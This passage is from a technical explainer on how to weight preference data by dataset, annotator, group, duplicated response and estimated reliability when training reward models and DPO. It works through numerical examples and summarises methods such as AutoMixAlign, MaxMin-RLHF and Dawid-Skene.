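A developer can give a small source more weight by scaling up the loss on its comparisons or by sampling them more often. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) shows that the two methods are equivalent when each training step uses the whole dataset, because doubling the loss on an example has the same effect as including it twice.

The methods differ in real training, where each step uses a small random batch. A batch of 32 comparisons drawn from the pooled example contains about three from B, each with weight 9 under s = 1, and about 3% of batches contain none. Resampling puts about 16 comparisons from each dataset into every batch, all with weight 1. The paper measures the extra noise from reweighting by Σq²/p, where p is a source's natural share of the data and q is its target share. For s = 1 this gives 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 = 2.8,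 which is also 10,000 divided by the effective sample size of 3,600. In the paper's experiments, resampling converged faster when the weights were very unequal, as predicted.

Reweighting can also waste computation. If every batch contains the same number of comparisons from each dataset, as in one version of Corrado and colleagues' method, a dataset with a weight near zero takes as much computation as any other but barely changes the model.

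Resampling risks overfitting B. By the time training has gone through A once, it has used each B comparison nine times, and a large network can memorise 1,000 comparisons instead of learning what they have in common. Reweighting uses each comparison once per pass but gives each B comparison nine times the weight. Both methods have the same minimum, so long training can overfit B either way. Cutting A down to 1,000 comparisons avoids the repetition but leaves an effective sample size of 2,000 instead of 3,600. A developer can check for overfitting by holding back some of B's comparisons and seeing whether the loss on them starts to rise.

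InstructGPT's developers had a related problem. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through shuffled comparisons showed the model the same text up to eight times. They therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which corresponds to s = 1 with each prompt treated as a source.

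### Choosing what counts as a source

A comparison belongs to a prompt, an annotator, a dataset and perhaps a demographic group, and the developer could equalise any of them. The choice makes a difference only under a certain condition. If source i has n_i comparisons and an average judgement x_i, then

pooled average − equal-source average = Cov(n, x) / (mean of n),

where Cov is the covariance across sources. When large and small sources hold similar views on average, the covariance is near zero and the choice hardly matters. In the two-dataset example the covariance is 800 and the mean size is 5,000, which gives the 16-point gap between 56% and 40%.

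Ghafouri and colleagues compared two weightings on a small sample. They had found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions, and had sorted the cases by likely cause. They averaged the gaps with each case counting equally, then with each participant counting equally. Within each category the two averages differed by less than one point, for example 36.5 against 36.8 for exchanges too trivial to have a real opinion about. Over all 44 cases they differed by 1.8 points (34.96 against 33.17). The more frequent contributors in this sample were therefore not very different from the rest. The comparison provides little evidence about reward models, since it concerns the size of inconsistencies and involves no training.

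Annotators are the natural unit when the aim is to represent people. Comparisons by one person share that person's tastes, so 400 comparisons from one annotator give less information about the public than one comparison from each of 400 people. One can measure this with an effective number of annotators, calculated by applying the effective-sample-size formula to annotators' total weights instead of the weights of single comparisons.

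A simplified version of Anthropic's early collection shows the trade-off. Suppose 115 annotators made 10,000 comparisons, with 20 of them making 400 each and the other 95 about 21 each.

| Rule | Weight held by the 20 most prolific | Effective sample size | Effective number of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (s = 0) | 80% | 10,000 | 31 |
| Cap of 100 per annotator | 50% | 6,400 | 66 |
| Square root (s = 1/2) | 48% | 6,100 | 70 |
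| Equal annotators (s = 1) | 17% | 2,900 | 115 |

Pooling makes the best use of the comparisons, but the result in effect reflects the preferences of only 31 people. Weighting all 115 people equally gives each comparison from an occasional contributor 19 times the influence of one from a prolific contributor, which would amplify mistakes if the occasional contributors were careless.

A cap limits an annotator's total weight to some number c by giving each of their n comparisons the weight min(1, c/n). Annotators below the cap keep full weight for every comparison, and those above it all have the same total. Here a cap of 100 has almost the same effect as the square root. No comparison counts for more than one under a cap, so it cannot inflate a handful of careless labels. Its other advantages are that it is easy to explain to annotators and limits how far one person can push the model by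 working long hours. The developer can apply the cap by discarding comparisons above it, but that would cut the effective sample size to 4,000, because the extra comparisons still make the estimate of each person's taste more precise when they are kept at a lower weight.

The unit also matters when a developer trains on only part of a dataset. A random tenth of the comparisons keeps most annotators but leaves few comparisons from each. *ResponseRank*, whose method depends on comparing an annotator's judgements with one another, instead put the 227 annotators of the MultiPref dataset in random order. It then added all of one person's comparisons at a time until it reached the target size. This preserves the patterns in each included person's judgements but represents fewer people.

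Any rule with s above zero depends on how the data are divided into sources. If a developer splits a dataset into two equal files, its total weight goes from n^(1−s) to 2 · (n/2)^(1−s), which is 2^s times as much. Under s = 1 the weight doubles, and splitting dataset A this way would raise the weighted share favouring the brief answer from 40% to 47% without any change in the data. Such splits don't affect pooling, but copying comparisons changes its result. Annotators are a safer unit than datasets because it is harder to divide one annotator into several, although one person can open several accounts.

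### Equal weights for groups

Developers can also give every group the same total weight and divide it equally among the group's comparisons. A comparison in group g then gets the weight 1/(K · N_g), where K is the number of groups and N_g is the number of comparisons in the group. This prevents a large group from outweighing a small one, while an annotator who made 3,000 comparisons still has more influence than a colleague in the same group who made three.

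*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in federated learning, where preference data stay on users' devices and a server averages the models trained there. Because the groups are unknown at the start, the server trains several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's held-out comparisons, and repeats. Once the groups are fixed, it samples users evenly across groups, averages their models within each group with weights proportional to data size, and averages the group models equally. Each user's device then fine-tunes the shared model on that user's comparisons.

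The test used 40 simulated users in four groups, who preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. Two groups had 15 members and two had 5. The table gives average accuracy on each user's own preferences.

| | Before fine-tuning | After 10 steps of fine-tuning | After 10 steps, with plain averaging trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 61.8% | 61.8% | 90.6% |
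| Balanced groups | 55.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Balancing led plain averaging by about 31 points, but by only 2 points when plain averaging had twice as many training rounds. After 80 steps of fine-tuning, the two methods were level at just under 94%. Imbalance between the groups had slowed learning but not prevented it. The number of groups the method looked for made little difference, as settings of two, three and four all gave between 91% and 93%.

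On real comparisons of Reddit summaries by 34 annotators, balancing reached 64.4% accuracy and plain averaging reached 63.0%. With two larger base models, balancing led by 1.8 and 0.9 points. These gains are small and could be partly due to chance, because accuracy varied by 6 to 9 points between annotators and the main results come from a single run.

For a developer who needs one signal for everybody, the most relevant column is accuracy before fine-tuning. The balanced model was barely better than guessing because groups with opposite tastes cancelled each other out. The same happened in the two-dataset example at s = 1/2, where the fitted reward difference was exactly zero. A shared model that favours no group is a good starting point when each user will adapt it. Without that adaptation, equal group weights leave the model with no preference between answers on questions where the groups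 are evenly opposed.

### Duplicated responses and long judgements

A dataset can be unbalanced even if every annotator contributes equally, because some kinds of response may appear far more often than others. Pooling the data ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against every response in the data, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. Adding a near-copy of one response can therefore change the Borda counts of all the others.

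Suppose 60% of people rank response X above both Y and Z, 40% rank it below both, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X then wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others.

| Responses in the data | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| X, Y, Z and a reworded Z | 0.575 | 0.600 |

Nobody has changed their mind, but Y overtakes X because Y does well against Z and now meets it twice.

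In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard Bradley-Terry fit has this weakness and proposed weights that remove it. They represent each response as a point in a feature space, such as a text embedding. The weight w(y) is the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss for a comparison between x and y by w(x) · w(y), so responses in crowded regions count for less.

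Procaccia and colleagues give an example with responses at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. The two opposite corners get weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them gets 0.25. When a fourth response is added close to one of the opposite corners, it and its neighbour share a weight of 0.42, and the other two get 0.34 and 0.24. By the formula for effective sample size, the three original responses count as 2.9 and the four as 3.0, so the near-copy adds almost nothing. The paper also proves that a close enough copy changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount, provided that annotators value similar responses similarly and every pair has been compared many times.

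The test used GPT-4o-mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. It compared two datasets, of which only the second contained near-copies. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, the rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same between the two datasets.

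The test shows that copies can change the result, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers note that real answers to such a prompt may not divide so sharply into topics. The theory also assumes many comparisons between each pair of responses, whereas most responses in real preference data appear in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one response.

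The weights have their own drawbacks. A developer has to choose the feature space and its boundaries, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the volumes have to be estimated, for instance by drawing random points and finding the nearest response to each. An embedding may also place a correct answer next to one with a single wrong figure, and the method would then treat them as near-copies although annotators value them very differently. Giving every region of the space equal weight is also debatable. An odd response far from all others gets a large weight, even if no language model would write anything like it. If responses are common in the data because the language model often writes them, a developer may want the reward model to be most accurate on those responses.

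The length of judgements can also give one dataset more influence than another. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and training often averages the loss over every token of that text. With equal numbers of prompts, a subject that needs 600-token judgements then has three times the influence of one that needs 200. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each subject by its target share divided by its actual share of the tokens. If the two subjects in this example should have equal influence, the factors are 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for the longer judgements and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the shorter ones. The full method improved average benchmark scores by about 5% over ordinary mixed training, but it also changes how the model learns its reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone.

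### Mixes that developers have published

Recent open reports usually give the number of examples from each dataset but seldom give a formula. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 with written human critiques and 48,000 without, following the design of an earlier project. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) samples by subject to get "balanced coverage", but the number of examples differs between subjects. From one dataset, it takes 4,973 general chat examples and 2,321 on science and technology.

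The DPO data for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cover 259,922 prompts from more than twenty datasets. Models generated the preference pairs, often with the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, so the mix balances tasks rather than people's opinions.

The developers started from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 examples, but capped WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the prompts. A footnote suggests they chose the cap because of their experience reading WildChat prompts. They then removed subjects one at a time, and in other runs filled half the sample with a single subject. Some results were surprising. For instance, adding coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. Finally, they drew up nine mixes by judgement and kept the best, which beat the random sample.

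Judging by the published counts, the outcome seems to resemble the two-level rule. The four mathematics datasets each supplied 10% to 11% as many prompts as they had in the preceding training stage, the three coding datasets 12% to 13%, and the three safety datasets 20% to 25%. Within each of these subjects, the datasets count roughly in proportion to their size, while the developers' choices set the balance between subjects. The two science datasets are an exception, as their rates were very different from each other.

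Developers can select data by criteria besides size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) picked examples from five DPO datasets by quality, difficulty and task, and its mix outperformed one of the five, TuluDPO, with 30% fewer examples. It also found that the best composition depends on the task.

All these projects judged their mixes mainly by benchmark scores. That is a reasonable way to balance coding against mathematics, where a better model is easy to recognise. But it can't show how much weight to give two groups of annotators who want different answers, because the benchmark's designers would first have to choose which group's answers score higher.

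Finding a good mix by trial and error is expensive even when the weights are for tasks, and Corrado and colleagues note that companies have to repeat the search as their datasets and products change. Equal weights avoid the search but can lead to too much training on easy tasks and too little on harder ones. A weight fixed before training cannot adjust to how quickly the model learns each task.

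## Weights that adjust during training

With a fixed weight, a model keeps training on a dataset it has already learned, which brings little benefit and can lead to overfitting. In one run by Corrado and colleagues, after half a pass through the data, a general model had a lower loss on coding comparisons than a model trained only on those comparisons.

A dataset's influence also depends on its gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that dataset fastest. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that hard examples usually produce larger gradients, so they change the model more than the same number of easy examples would. Gradients can also conflict, so that a step that lowers the loss on one dataset raises it on another.

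Developers can respond by recalculating the weights as training proceeds. The methods differ mainly in what they measure to set the weights.

### Weights from gradients

Zeng and colleagues' method, MORE, trains one reward model on several datasets. Every batch contains comparisons from each dataset. At each step the method computes a gradient g_i for each dataset, using only the final scoring layer to save time, and then chooses the weights λ_i that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

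minimise ‖Σ λ_i g_i‖², with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1.

For example, if two datasets have perpendicular gradients of lengths 3 and 1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. A small step then lowers both losses by the same amount. MORE therefore gives less weight to the dataset with the larger gradient, so that the model learns what the datasets share and less of what is specific to one of them.

The method helps little when datasets disagree outright. In the earlier two-dataset example, 60% of dataset A's comparisons and 20% of dataset B's favour the brief answer. If the model starts out indifferent, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B cancel them exactly, so the model stays indifferent however long it trains.

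In tests on five public datasets, MORE barely changed accuracy but improved calibration, meaning how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness was 72.3%, against 72.4% for pooling, while the calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.014. The researchers then sampled four answers per prompt from a language model and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 preferred the language model tuned with MORE's reward model in 45% of cases and the one tuned with the pooled reward model in 32%. The cause is unclear. Better calibration alone can't explain the improvement, because picking the best of four answers depends only on the order of their scores.

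### Weights from accuracy

A simpler approach is to sample more from whichever part of the data the model predicts worst. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, used GPT-4 to sort about 46,000 comparisons by the quality on which the two responses differed most: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone or specificity. Training starts with equal sampling from all six parts. Every 128 steps, it updates each part's sampling weight:

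λ_i ← λ_i + η(ū − u_i),

where u_i is the reward model's accuracy on part i, ū is the average accuracy and η sets the speed of adjustment. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. With η = 0.5, a part that is 10 points below average gains 5 percentage points of the sample before rescaling.

Adaptive sampling raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 68.6 to 71.5. On a filtered version of the data, the gain was smaller, from 70.4 to 72.1. In a deliberately unbalanced mix, where four parts were ten times as large as the other two, equal sampling reached only 70% to 95% of the adaptive method's performance, depending on the part. Pooling did poorly on the two small parts.

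The weakness of this rule is that the highest achievable accuracy differs between datasets. If annotators agree about tone only 65% of the time, the model's accuracy on tone will stay low however long it trains, and the rule will keep adding weight to the tone data. To avoid this, a method needs some estimate of how well a model could do on each dataset.

### AutoMixAlign and excess loss

Corrado and colleagues' AutoMixAlign gets this estimate by training a separate *specialist* model on each dataset with DPO. The specialist's loss on a comparison serves as the target for the *generalist*, the single model that the developer wants. The difference between the two is the *excess loss*:

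excess loss = generalist's loss − specialist's loss.

The method clips excess loss at zero for each comparison. Once the generalist matches the specialist on a comparison, that comparison has no further effect on training, and doing better than the specialist earns no credit that could offset a failure elsewhere. The objective is to make the worst dataset's average as small as possible:

min over θ of max over i of (1/n_i) Σ max{ L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0 },

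where θ stands for the generalist's parameters, θ_i for those of specialist i, and the sum runs over the n_i comparisons z in dataset i.

The two-dataset example shows why the subtraction matters. Dataset A is split 60–40, so no single reward difference can bring its average loss below 0.67. Dataset B is split 20–80, so its loss can fall to 0.50. The table compares pooling with two minimax rules, one using the raw loss and the other using the clipped excess loss.

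| Rule | Weight on A | Fitted share favouring the brief answer | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 90% | 56% | 0.24 |
| Minimise the larger raw loss | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Minimise the larger excess loss | 48% | 40% | −0.39 |

The raw loss gives A three-quarters of the weight only because A's annotators disagree more. Excess loss removes most of this effect and gives nearly the same result as weighting the two datasets equally. The number of comparisons in each dataset has no effect under either minimax rule.

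AutoMixAlign has two versions. The reweighting version draws the same number of comparisons from each dataset and multiplies each dataset's weight by e raised to that dataset's average excess loss in the batch. It rescales the weights to sum to one, then mixes in 10% equal weighting so that no dataset drops out. If two datasets start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 for ten steps, the weights become 88% and 12%, or 84% and 16% after mixing. The next update multiplies each dataset's loss by its mixed weight.

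The resampling version uses the weights as sampling probabilities instead, and every comparison it draws counts equally. A dataset with a low weight rarely appears in a batch, so its weight has few chances to rise. To compensate, the method divides the dataset's excess loss by its current weight before updating the weights.

### How well AutoMixAlign worked

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on combinations of datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. The table gives average benchmark scores for the skills in each combination.

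| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pooling | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

Neither fixed mix, pooling or equal sampling, was reliable. With three datasets, pooling beat equal sampling by 6 points, largely because equal sampling cut the score on one coding test from 49.9 to 27.7. With helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling beat pooling by nearly 4 points. With helpfulness and coding, both scored below the model they started from. The two adaptive versions had the highest averages in all three cases, although with helpfulness and harmlessness they beat equal sampling by less than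 a point.

It is less clear how much adjusting the weights contributes to this success. One variant with all three datasets kept the clipped excess loss but fixed the weights at equal values. It scored 52.1 in the resampling code and 52.6 in the reweighting code, compared with 45.0 for equal sampling with the ordinary loss. Clipping therefore accounts for most of the gain over equal sampling, and adjusting the weights added only 1 to 2 points. Fixing the weights at their average from an adaptive run gave 50.7 with resampling and 54.1 with reweighting.

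Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers evaluated one model per method. The two variants with equal weights follow almost the same procedure, yet they scored 13.9 and 9.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality. There is thus stronger evidence that a model should stop training on what it has already learned than there is for shifting weight between datasets.

Reweighting did worse than resampling in a further test, which combined 10,000 harmlessness comparisons with ten copies of a set of 250 coding comparisons and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting draws equally from all 11 tasks, so it used only about 1,136 harmlessness comparisons in one pass. Its model gave at most 90% non-toxic answers, while the model trained with resampling, which quickly shifted towards the harmlessness data, reached almost 100%.

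Copying a dataset does not change the minimax objective itself, because the largest excess loss stays the same. This is an advantage over equal source weights, which would give ten copies ten times the weight.

Training the specialists doubles the number of training steps regardless of the number of datasets, because each specialist trains only on its own data. The specialists can train in parallel. The extra compute is modest compared with trying several mixes, but large compared with training once with a reasonable fixed mix. Corrado and colleagues note that developers could estimate the target losses with less compute by using much smaller models.

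### Protecting the worst-served group of people

The same minimax idea can be applied to groups of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a language model π to minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g contains group g's comparisons. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which now more often refers to an unrelated training algorithm.) Each step draws a comparison and multiplies the weight of its group by e raised to the loss, scaled up for small groups. A group that has had high losses throughout training therefore ends up with a high weight.

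The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently, which is much easier than finding one answer for everyone. Without the name, opposing groups would have to share the same scores, as A and B do in the example above.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model. Each training comparison paired a country's most popular answer with another chosen at random. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. The two countries that gained weight had started with the lowest accuracy. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so weights based on size would not have addressed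 the problem. The researchers say the method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the idea to rewards instead of losses. They fit a reward model r_u to each group u and train the language model to maximise

min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the first term is the average reward of the worst-off group and KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains on that group's reward model.

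GPT-4 simulated the annotators in the main experiments. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. It covers three pairs of groups and lists the larger group in each 10:1 mix first.

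| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooling, groups equal | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooling, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

For the smaller group, MaxMin's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher than that of pooling with unequal groups. However, the only user split the paper describes for training MaxMin is an even one, so pooling with equal groups is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin leads it by 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

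Shirali and colleagues' argument against worst-off rules also applies to MaxMin, because adding an arbitrary constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids this problem because a DPO loss depends only on reward differences.

### Known and inferred groups

Ramesh and colleagues need a group label for every comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups, but they need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer must set the number of groups in advance. Their algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. In a test with two clearly different groups, it sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

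Sorting raters into groups can be difficult even when the raters are simulated. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, clustered 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The inferred groups matched the true ones with a score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Using a separate reward model for each inferred group still reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Rough groups can therefore help, but a minimax rule would protect the worst-served inferred group, which may not correspond to any real group of people.

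*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by inferring groups without annotator identities. It fits several reward models at once and lets the mix of groups vary with the prompt. A single comparison can't show whether people disagree, so the groups the method finds depend heavily on how the network generalises from one response to another. The method then uses each user's context to choose among the reward models, which suits personalisation better than training one signal for everybody.

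### Noise can attract weight

A careless group has a high loss because the model cannot predict its choices. A rule that gives more weight to groups with high loss will therefore train the model more on the least useful data. Suppose careful annotators compare one pair of answers 9,000 times and favour the brief answer in 80% of comparisons, while people clicking at random supply another 1,000 comparisons of the same pair.

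| Rule | Weight on the random clicks | Fitted share favouring the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 10% | 77% |
| Minimise the larger raw loss | 100% | 50% |
| Minimise the larger excess loss | 47% | 65% |

With the raw loss, the random clicks get all the weight and the model learns nothing. Subtracting a specialist's loss helps, but still works much worse than pooling. The specialist for the random clicks correctly scores the answers equally, so any preference in the generalist adds excess loss on that dataset. The harm would be smaller if the random clicks covered different prompts, because a large network could score answers equally on those prompts and still learn the careful annotators' preferences on the others.

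Specialists can also make label noise look learnable. AutoMixAlign trains each specialist for up to three passes, then calculates its loss on the same comparisons. A specialist that has memorised a wrong label has a low loss on that comparison, so the generalist appears to have something left to learn from it. Measuring the specialist's loss on held-out comparisons would be safer. Corrado and colleagues discuss label noise as a reason to use excess loss, but their main experiments do not add noise to test this.

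The clearest measurements come from image classification. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested Group DRO, the method from which AutoMixAlign takes its reweighting step, on a benchmark of bird photographs. Accuracy in the worst group was 90.6% with clean labels and 52.2% with 30% of labels corrupted, which is close to guessing between two classes. A method designed for noisy labels held up better, so at least part of the drop was avoidable. The size of the effect on preference data is unknown, but 30% is not an extreme rate of disagreement between annotators.

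Newer methods do not clearly solve the problem. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tracks which groups remain difficult and proposes extending the approach to preference training. It lists noisy groups alongside hard and rare ones as candidates for extra weight, although more training can't make random labels predictable. *TPO* (2026) makes DPO robust to changes in labels, prompts and group weights together. It adds a penalty to each group's loss that grows with the label change the developer allows for. Allowing for more change in a noisy group therefore raises that group's loss and could give it even more weight.

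### What the worst-served group can cost everyone else

Even with perfect data, a minimax rule can sacrifice a large benefit to most people for a small benefit to a few. Suppose that 95% of users value answer X at 3 and answer Y at 0, while 5% value X at 0 and Y at 0.5. A model that always writes X gives an average utility of 2.85. Ignoring the penalty for drift, the max-min policy writes X only one time in seven, which gives both groups an average of 0.43. Compared with always writing X, each minority user gains 0.43 and each majority user loses 2.57. The policy would be the same if the minority were one user in a million.

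Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments did not show such a drawback. For the larger group, MaxMin's win rate was at most about one point below that of the best pooled model. But the researchers gave the two groups equal weight when averaging the results, so a developer whose users mostly belong to one group should reweight them to match its own users. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They suggest a parameter to balance worst-case and average performance, but leave open how to set it.

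A small group can also shift the result by accident. If dataset B had only 10 comparisons instead of 1,000, the excess-loss rule would still give it about half the weight. The effective sample size would drop to about 37, even though A has 9,000 comparisons. The share of B favouring the brief answer would have a standard error of 13 percentage points, and roughly half of any error would carry over into the fitted share for everyone. A few people who coordinated their answers could shift the result on purpose if the developer treated them as a separate group.

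One remedy is to limit how far the weights can move. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, penalise departures from equal group weights, with strength ν. With one common form of penalty, each group's weight is proportional to e^(loss/ν). Losses of 0.3 and 0.1 give weights of 73% and 27% when ν is 0.2, and 55% and 45% when ν is 1. They prove that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result even with arbitrarily wrong labels, but only for a single-neuron model. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a similar limit in a method that learns how robust training should be.

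These penalties pull the weights towards equality between groups, so a group of ten people still starts with the same weight as a group of ten thousand. A developer who wants each group's influence to reflect its size could instead penalise departures from its share of the population. A small group with high losses would then gain some weight, but it would need a much higher loss to gain as much as it does under the minimax rule.

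## Estimating reliability and weighting by it

The minimax rules of the previous section can give random clicks extra weight. Reliability weighting instead estimates how often each annotator is right and gives careless annotators less influence. It assumes that each pair of responses has one answer the designers want to recover, so it treats dissent as error. This assumption fails when people want different things.

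### Voting when accuracies are known

Suppose that three annotators judge the same pair and are right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. They make their mistakes independently, and nothing favours either response beforehand. A vote from an annotator with accuracy p then multiplies the odds that the chosen response is the better one by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

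w = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get log-odds weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two combined. The weighted vote is therefore right in 90% of cases, while a simple majority is right in 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 79.2%. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first. An annotator who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts as evidence for the other response.

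The logarithm matters because weighting each vote in proportion to p itself would give the two weaker annotators a combined weight of 1.2 against the stronger annotator's 0.9, so the result would always match a majority vote.

The same calculation gives the probability that each label is correct. If all three annotators agree, the response they chose has a 95% probability of being the better one. If the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of the first annotator's choice, or 80%. A developer can train on these probabilities instead of treating both labels as certain.

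### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers seldom know how accurate their annotators are. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it from the labels alone, provided that several people label the same items. Their model gives each annotator j a *confusion matrix*, whose entry C_tk is the probability that the annotator gives label k when the true label is t. It also has a base rate π_t for each true label. The fitting method, expectation-maximisation (EM), repeats two steps:

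1. Expectation: for each item, calculate the probability of each true label, P(t) ∝ π_t × (the product over annotators of C_tk for the label k that each one gave).
2. Maximisation: re-estimate each C_tk as the share of label k among the items that the annotator labelled, counting each item by its P(t). Set π_t to the average of P(t).

Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, although the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

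To illustrate the steps, suppose the accuracies of the same three annotators, now called A, B and C, are unknown. For simplicity, each annotator has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix, and the base rate is even. If they judge 100 pairs, the expected pattern of votes is as follows.

| | Pairs | Round 1 | Round 6 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the majority is right when: | | | | |
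| all three agree | 34 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 18 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 24 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 24 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Estimated accuracy of A | | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Estimated accuracy of B and of C | | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The procedure starts by taking the majority's answer as the truth. A agrees with the majority on 82 pairs and B and C on 76 each, which gives the first estimates of accuracy. On the 18 pairs where A stands alone, these estimates put the odds against A at (0.76/0.24)² / (0.82/0.18) = 2.2, or a 69% probability that A is wrong. The next maximisation step therefore counts A as partly right on those pairs, which lowers the estimated accuracy of B and C relative to A's. By round 6, A's vote outweighs the other two combined, and after hundreds of rounds the estimates settle at the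 true values.

The information comes from how often people agree. When errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability

½ + ½ (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

A agrees with B on 58% of pairs and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. These rates give three equations in the three annotators' accuracies. Solving for A's accuracy, p_A, gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p_A = 0.9. With only two annotators, there would be one equation for two accuracies, so we couldn't tell who was making the mistakes.

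### How the estimates fail

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same table. When EM starts from the majority vote, it reaches the solution in which most annotators are usually right. If most of them are usually wrong, for instance because they cannot spot a fluent but false answer, the method gives the most weight to the people who are fooled most often.

Shared errors can do as much damage. Suppose that B and C always vote the same way, perhaps because both pick the longer response, and are still right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every pair, and each agrees with A on 58% of pairs. The equations give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A only 58%. The resulting labels are right 60% of the time, although A alone would have been right 90% of the time.

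Finally, agreement rates are noisy when annotators share few items. Over 100 shared pairs, a rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, while the agreement between B and C exceeds chance by only 2 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point requires 10,000 shared pairs. PRISM has no shared items, so the method cannot be applied to it.

### Why a simple reliability score barely helps

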